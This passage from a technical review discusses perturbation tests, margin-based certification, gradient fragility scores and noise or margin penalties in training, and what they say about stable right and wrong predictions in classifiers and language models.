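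"Stability" can also mean something other than resistance to flips. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, estimate how far the final activation can move before the output probabilities change by more than a set amount. This distance had a correlation of 0.62 with the margin among 360 confident predictions, but −0.40 among 309 more varied prompts, where it rose almost in step with the number of tokens sharing the probability. When probability is spread over thousands of tokens, no token's probability can change much, so the distribution counts as stable even if a tiny perturbation would put a different token first.

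### Whether flips reveal more than confidence does

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, argue that perturbation tests mostly give the same information as the margin. Their mathematics applies to any model that picks the highest logit, but their measurements may not carry over to language models because they studied image classifiers and perturbed the images rather than the activations.

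Let $\Delta$ be the vector of changes that a perturbation makes to all the logits. A flip requires some rival $j$ to gain at least the margin $g$ on the leader $L$, so

$$g \leq \Delta_j - \Delta_L \leq |\Delta_j| + |\Delta_L| \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

The margin can be measured without perturbing the model, so a perturbation test can add information only if perturbations shift the logits of wrong answers differently from those of right answers with the same margin.

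Kalita and Singh tested image classifiers by applying six mild edits to each image, such as a rotation of 2 degrees or a slight blur. Among predictions with similar margins, the size of the logit change barely distinguished right from wrong, with an AUROC of 51.5. A score based on how well the predictions survived the edits reached 81.9 across 16 combinations of network and dataset. The probability of the top label did better, at 87.6, and the perturbation score took 8 to 15 times as much computing.

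The same inequality can be used to identify stable predictions with little computation. Kalita and Singh measured how much the edits changed the logits on one set of images, then certified the prediction for any new image whose margin exceeded nearly all of those changes. At the 5% risk level, they certified predictions for 23% of the images, and only 0.02% of all images had a certified prediction that flipped. Certified predictions were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the rest.

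Perturbation did help when the original confidence was misleading. On images with added noise, the perturbation score beat the margin by 5 to 11 points, apparently because the blur removed some of the noise. It was also better for detecting images that an attacker had altered to make the classifier confidently wrong. For the smallest alterations, its AUROC was 83, compared with 37 for ordinary confidence, which is worse than chance. An attacker who knew about the test could evade it, but only 6% to 9% of those attacks still changed the prediction.

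The small gains that Liu and colleagues found on trivia questions fit this account, as does the strong score of predictive entropy without noise. The account may still fail for perturbations inside a language model, because later layers correct some perturbations and amplify others, and they might do so differently for well-known facts than for guesses. To find out, researchers would have to compare right and wrong answers with the same margin.

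### Wrong answers that survive perturbation

Some wrong answers are very stable. Kalita and Singh found many in retinal-scan classifiers trained on few examples of some conditions. One classifier recognized only 12% of the scans showing drusen, a type of deposit in the eye, yet its wrong predictions for them were as stable as any others. Kalita and Singh reproduced the effect in another classifier by removing 98% of the bird and cat pictures from its training data. It then recognized birds and cats only 9% of the time, but 82% of the edits left its predictions for them unchanged.

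Language models could make stable errors for a similar reason. If a model has learned to guess "actor" no matter who the question is about, as Ghosal and colleagues describe, noise in its representation of the person would hardly affect its answer.

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) calls such confident and stable errors stubborn hallucinations. By its definition, small noise in the token vectors barely changes the output distribution for these errors. The same is true of well-known facts, so counting flips can't distinguish the two.

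They propose looking at how the model's weights would need to change instead. The gradient $g$ is the direction and size of the change that would most quickly make the model's own answer less probable. Their software computes it for the last layer, once on the clean prompt and once with Gaussian noise added to the token vectors, and combines the two into

$$S = \lVert g_{\text{clean}} \rVert \, \bigl(1 - \cos(g_{\text{clean}}, g_{\text{noisy}})\bigr)$$

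A high fragility score suggests an error. The reason may be that many weights support a real fact, so small changes to them do little harm, whereas a memorized mistake depends on precise weight values. In tests, the maximum curvature of the loss was on average 2.5 times as large for stubborn errors as for facts, and the score had a correlation of 0.855 with this curvature. The score reportedly detects errors better than entropy-based measures.

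The theory does not fully match the score. It assumes the clean gradient is zero, which would make $S$ zero for every answer. In practice, the clean gradient shrinks as the model becomes more certain, so the first factor of $S$ partly measures ordinary confidence. The second factor is new and measures a kind of sensitivity that can exist even when the answer does not flip.

### Training with noise

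If models met perturbations during training, they might learn to withstand them. Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, add Gaussian noise to a few layers during fine-tuning. They first run the model with and without noise to see which layers the noise disturbs most and least relative to their normal activity, then choose layers from one end of that ranking. The training loss has three parts:

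- the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the right token, without noise
- a penalty for differences between the noisy output and a smoothed version of the clean one
- a smaller penalty for differences between two noisy runs

They fine-tuned five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on 832 simple questions and answers with added noise, and compared them with copies fine-tuned on the same data without noise. On the harder version of MMLU, all four noise settings raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's score from 17.4 to between 18.3 and 18.8, but slightly lowered Gemma-3-1B's. For Mistral-7B, 3 of 20 settings beat training without noise, 1 tied and 16 were worse, all by about a point or less. With so many settings, picking the best one afterward would make almost any method look helpful.

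They also asked the models 208 questions in 17 categories and used another language model, Grok 3, to grade the answers. Mistral's score on causes of disease rose from 93.3% to 100%, but its scores on animals and on the subjects of paintings fell below those of the original model. With about 12 questions per category, one answer can change a score by 8 points. These results measure accuracy and do not show whether the trained models withstand internal noise better.

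In *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use noise to solve a problem in reinforcement learning. Developers usually generate a model's answers with fast software and then calculate the training updates with different software. Because the two round numbers differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The training update depends on the ratio

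$$\rho = \frac{\text{probability in the training software}}{\text{probability in the generating software}}$$

and extreme ratios can destabilize training. Ye and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the input of every layer, but only when calculating the numerator, and the model learns how strong the noise should be. The updates then favor weights that work across a small neighborhood of activations. The noise has to be strong enough to cover the rounding differences but weak enough to leave the model's behavior intact.

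The gains on five sets of math problems were modest but appeared in all three setups:

| Setup | Best method without noise | Best method with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.4 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, running code over several turns | 48.7 | 50.5 |

Training also became more stable, whereas two of the methods without noise collapsed late in training on the smallest model. In the third setup, adding noise to all layers scored 50.5, while adding it to only a few scored 48.3 to 48.7. Noise in the logits alone worked worst in a test on single-turn math, which suggests that it matters more to disturb the computation than its result. But Ye and colleagues studied math, not factual recall, and did not test whether the trained models' answers were harder to flip.

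### Training for a wider margin

A more direct approach is to train the margin itself. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, which also measured the flips that batching causes, adds a penalty for small margins to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; m - (z_1 - z_2)\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two highest logits, $m$ is the target margin and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is a hinge loss, which is positive only when the margin is below the target. With a target of 1.5, a margin of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1.0 and a margin of 2 gives none.

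The study set $m$ to twice $Q$, where $Q$ is a disturbance that only one in a thousand rounding differences exceeds. The doubling was meant to allow for the leader losing $Q$ while the runner-up gained $Q$. But the study had measured $Q$ as a change in the margin, which already includes both movements, so a margin above $Q$ would have been enough. Still, of the five targets tried, the doubled one gave the largest reduction in small margins for each unit of lost prediction quality.

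The main test fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, with and without the penalty:

| Target margin | Flips caused by batching | Reduction in flips | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 197 | | 35.94% |
| 0.375 | 177 | 10% | 34.65% |
| 0.75 | 139 | 29% | 33.51% |
| 1.5 | 128 | 35% | 33.06% |

At the highest target, the share of answers that differed at any token between a single run and a batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points, with larger losses where the share of differing answers fell more. The 1.3-point loss could be due to chance.

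The penalty made flips rarer, but the typical flip still happened at a small margin, 0.125, in every version. The training also narrowed the spread of margins. The smallest ones grew, but the top 5% started at 12.0 instead of 13.9, because keeping a margin above the target does not reduce the penalty.

These results may not extend to factual recall in large models. The models trained in the study had about half a billion weights or fewer, and the benefit was mostly limited to text like the training data. A model trained on math showed no improvement on programming tasks. GPT-2 models and Pythia-410M also responded poorly to the penalty, and the study found no explanation.

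### How the penalty can protect a wrong fact

The penalty widens the lead of the top-ranked token, whether or not that token is correct. An earlier version was designed to widen the lead of the correct token instead, but it reduced the typical margin from 1.125 to 0.625. When the correct token ranked third or seventh, training raised it until it was nearly level with the leader, which created new near-ties. The penalty therefore no longer depends on correctness, which is handled by the cross-entropy loss.

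A simplified case shows which of the two wins when they conflict. Suppose that the right answer is "Paris", that "Lyon" leads it by less than the target, that no other token matters, and that training can adjust both logits directly. A small training step of size $\eta$ then changes the lead of "Lyon" by

$$2\eta\,(\lambda - p_{\text{Lyon}})$$

The cross-entropy loss contributes the negative term and the penalty contributes the positive one. The study used $\lambda = 1$, and a probability is always below 1, so the positive term is larger and the wrong answer's lead grows until it reaches the target. If the target is 1.5 and "Lyon" starts 0.1 ahead, its probability rises from 52% to 82%, whereas ordinary training would have put "Paris" ahead.

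In a real model, many examples share the same weights, so other training data could still correct the mistake. But the calculation may explain why accuracy fell as the target rose. The cross-entropy loss would outweigh a weaker penalty, but $\lambda = 0.1$ had no effect on flips in the study. An alternative, which the study did not test, is to apply the penalty only where the model's top token is already correct.

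Widening every margin would also make errors harder to detect. Small margins are useful warnings because they are more common in wrong answers than in right ones. A model trained to keep margins of at least 1.5 whenever possible would have fewer small margins, and it could begin to repeat the same false answer on every run where its answers used to vary.
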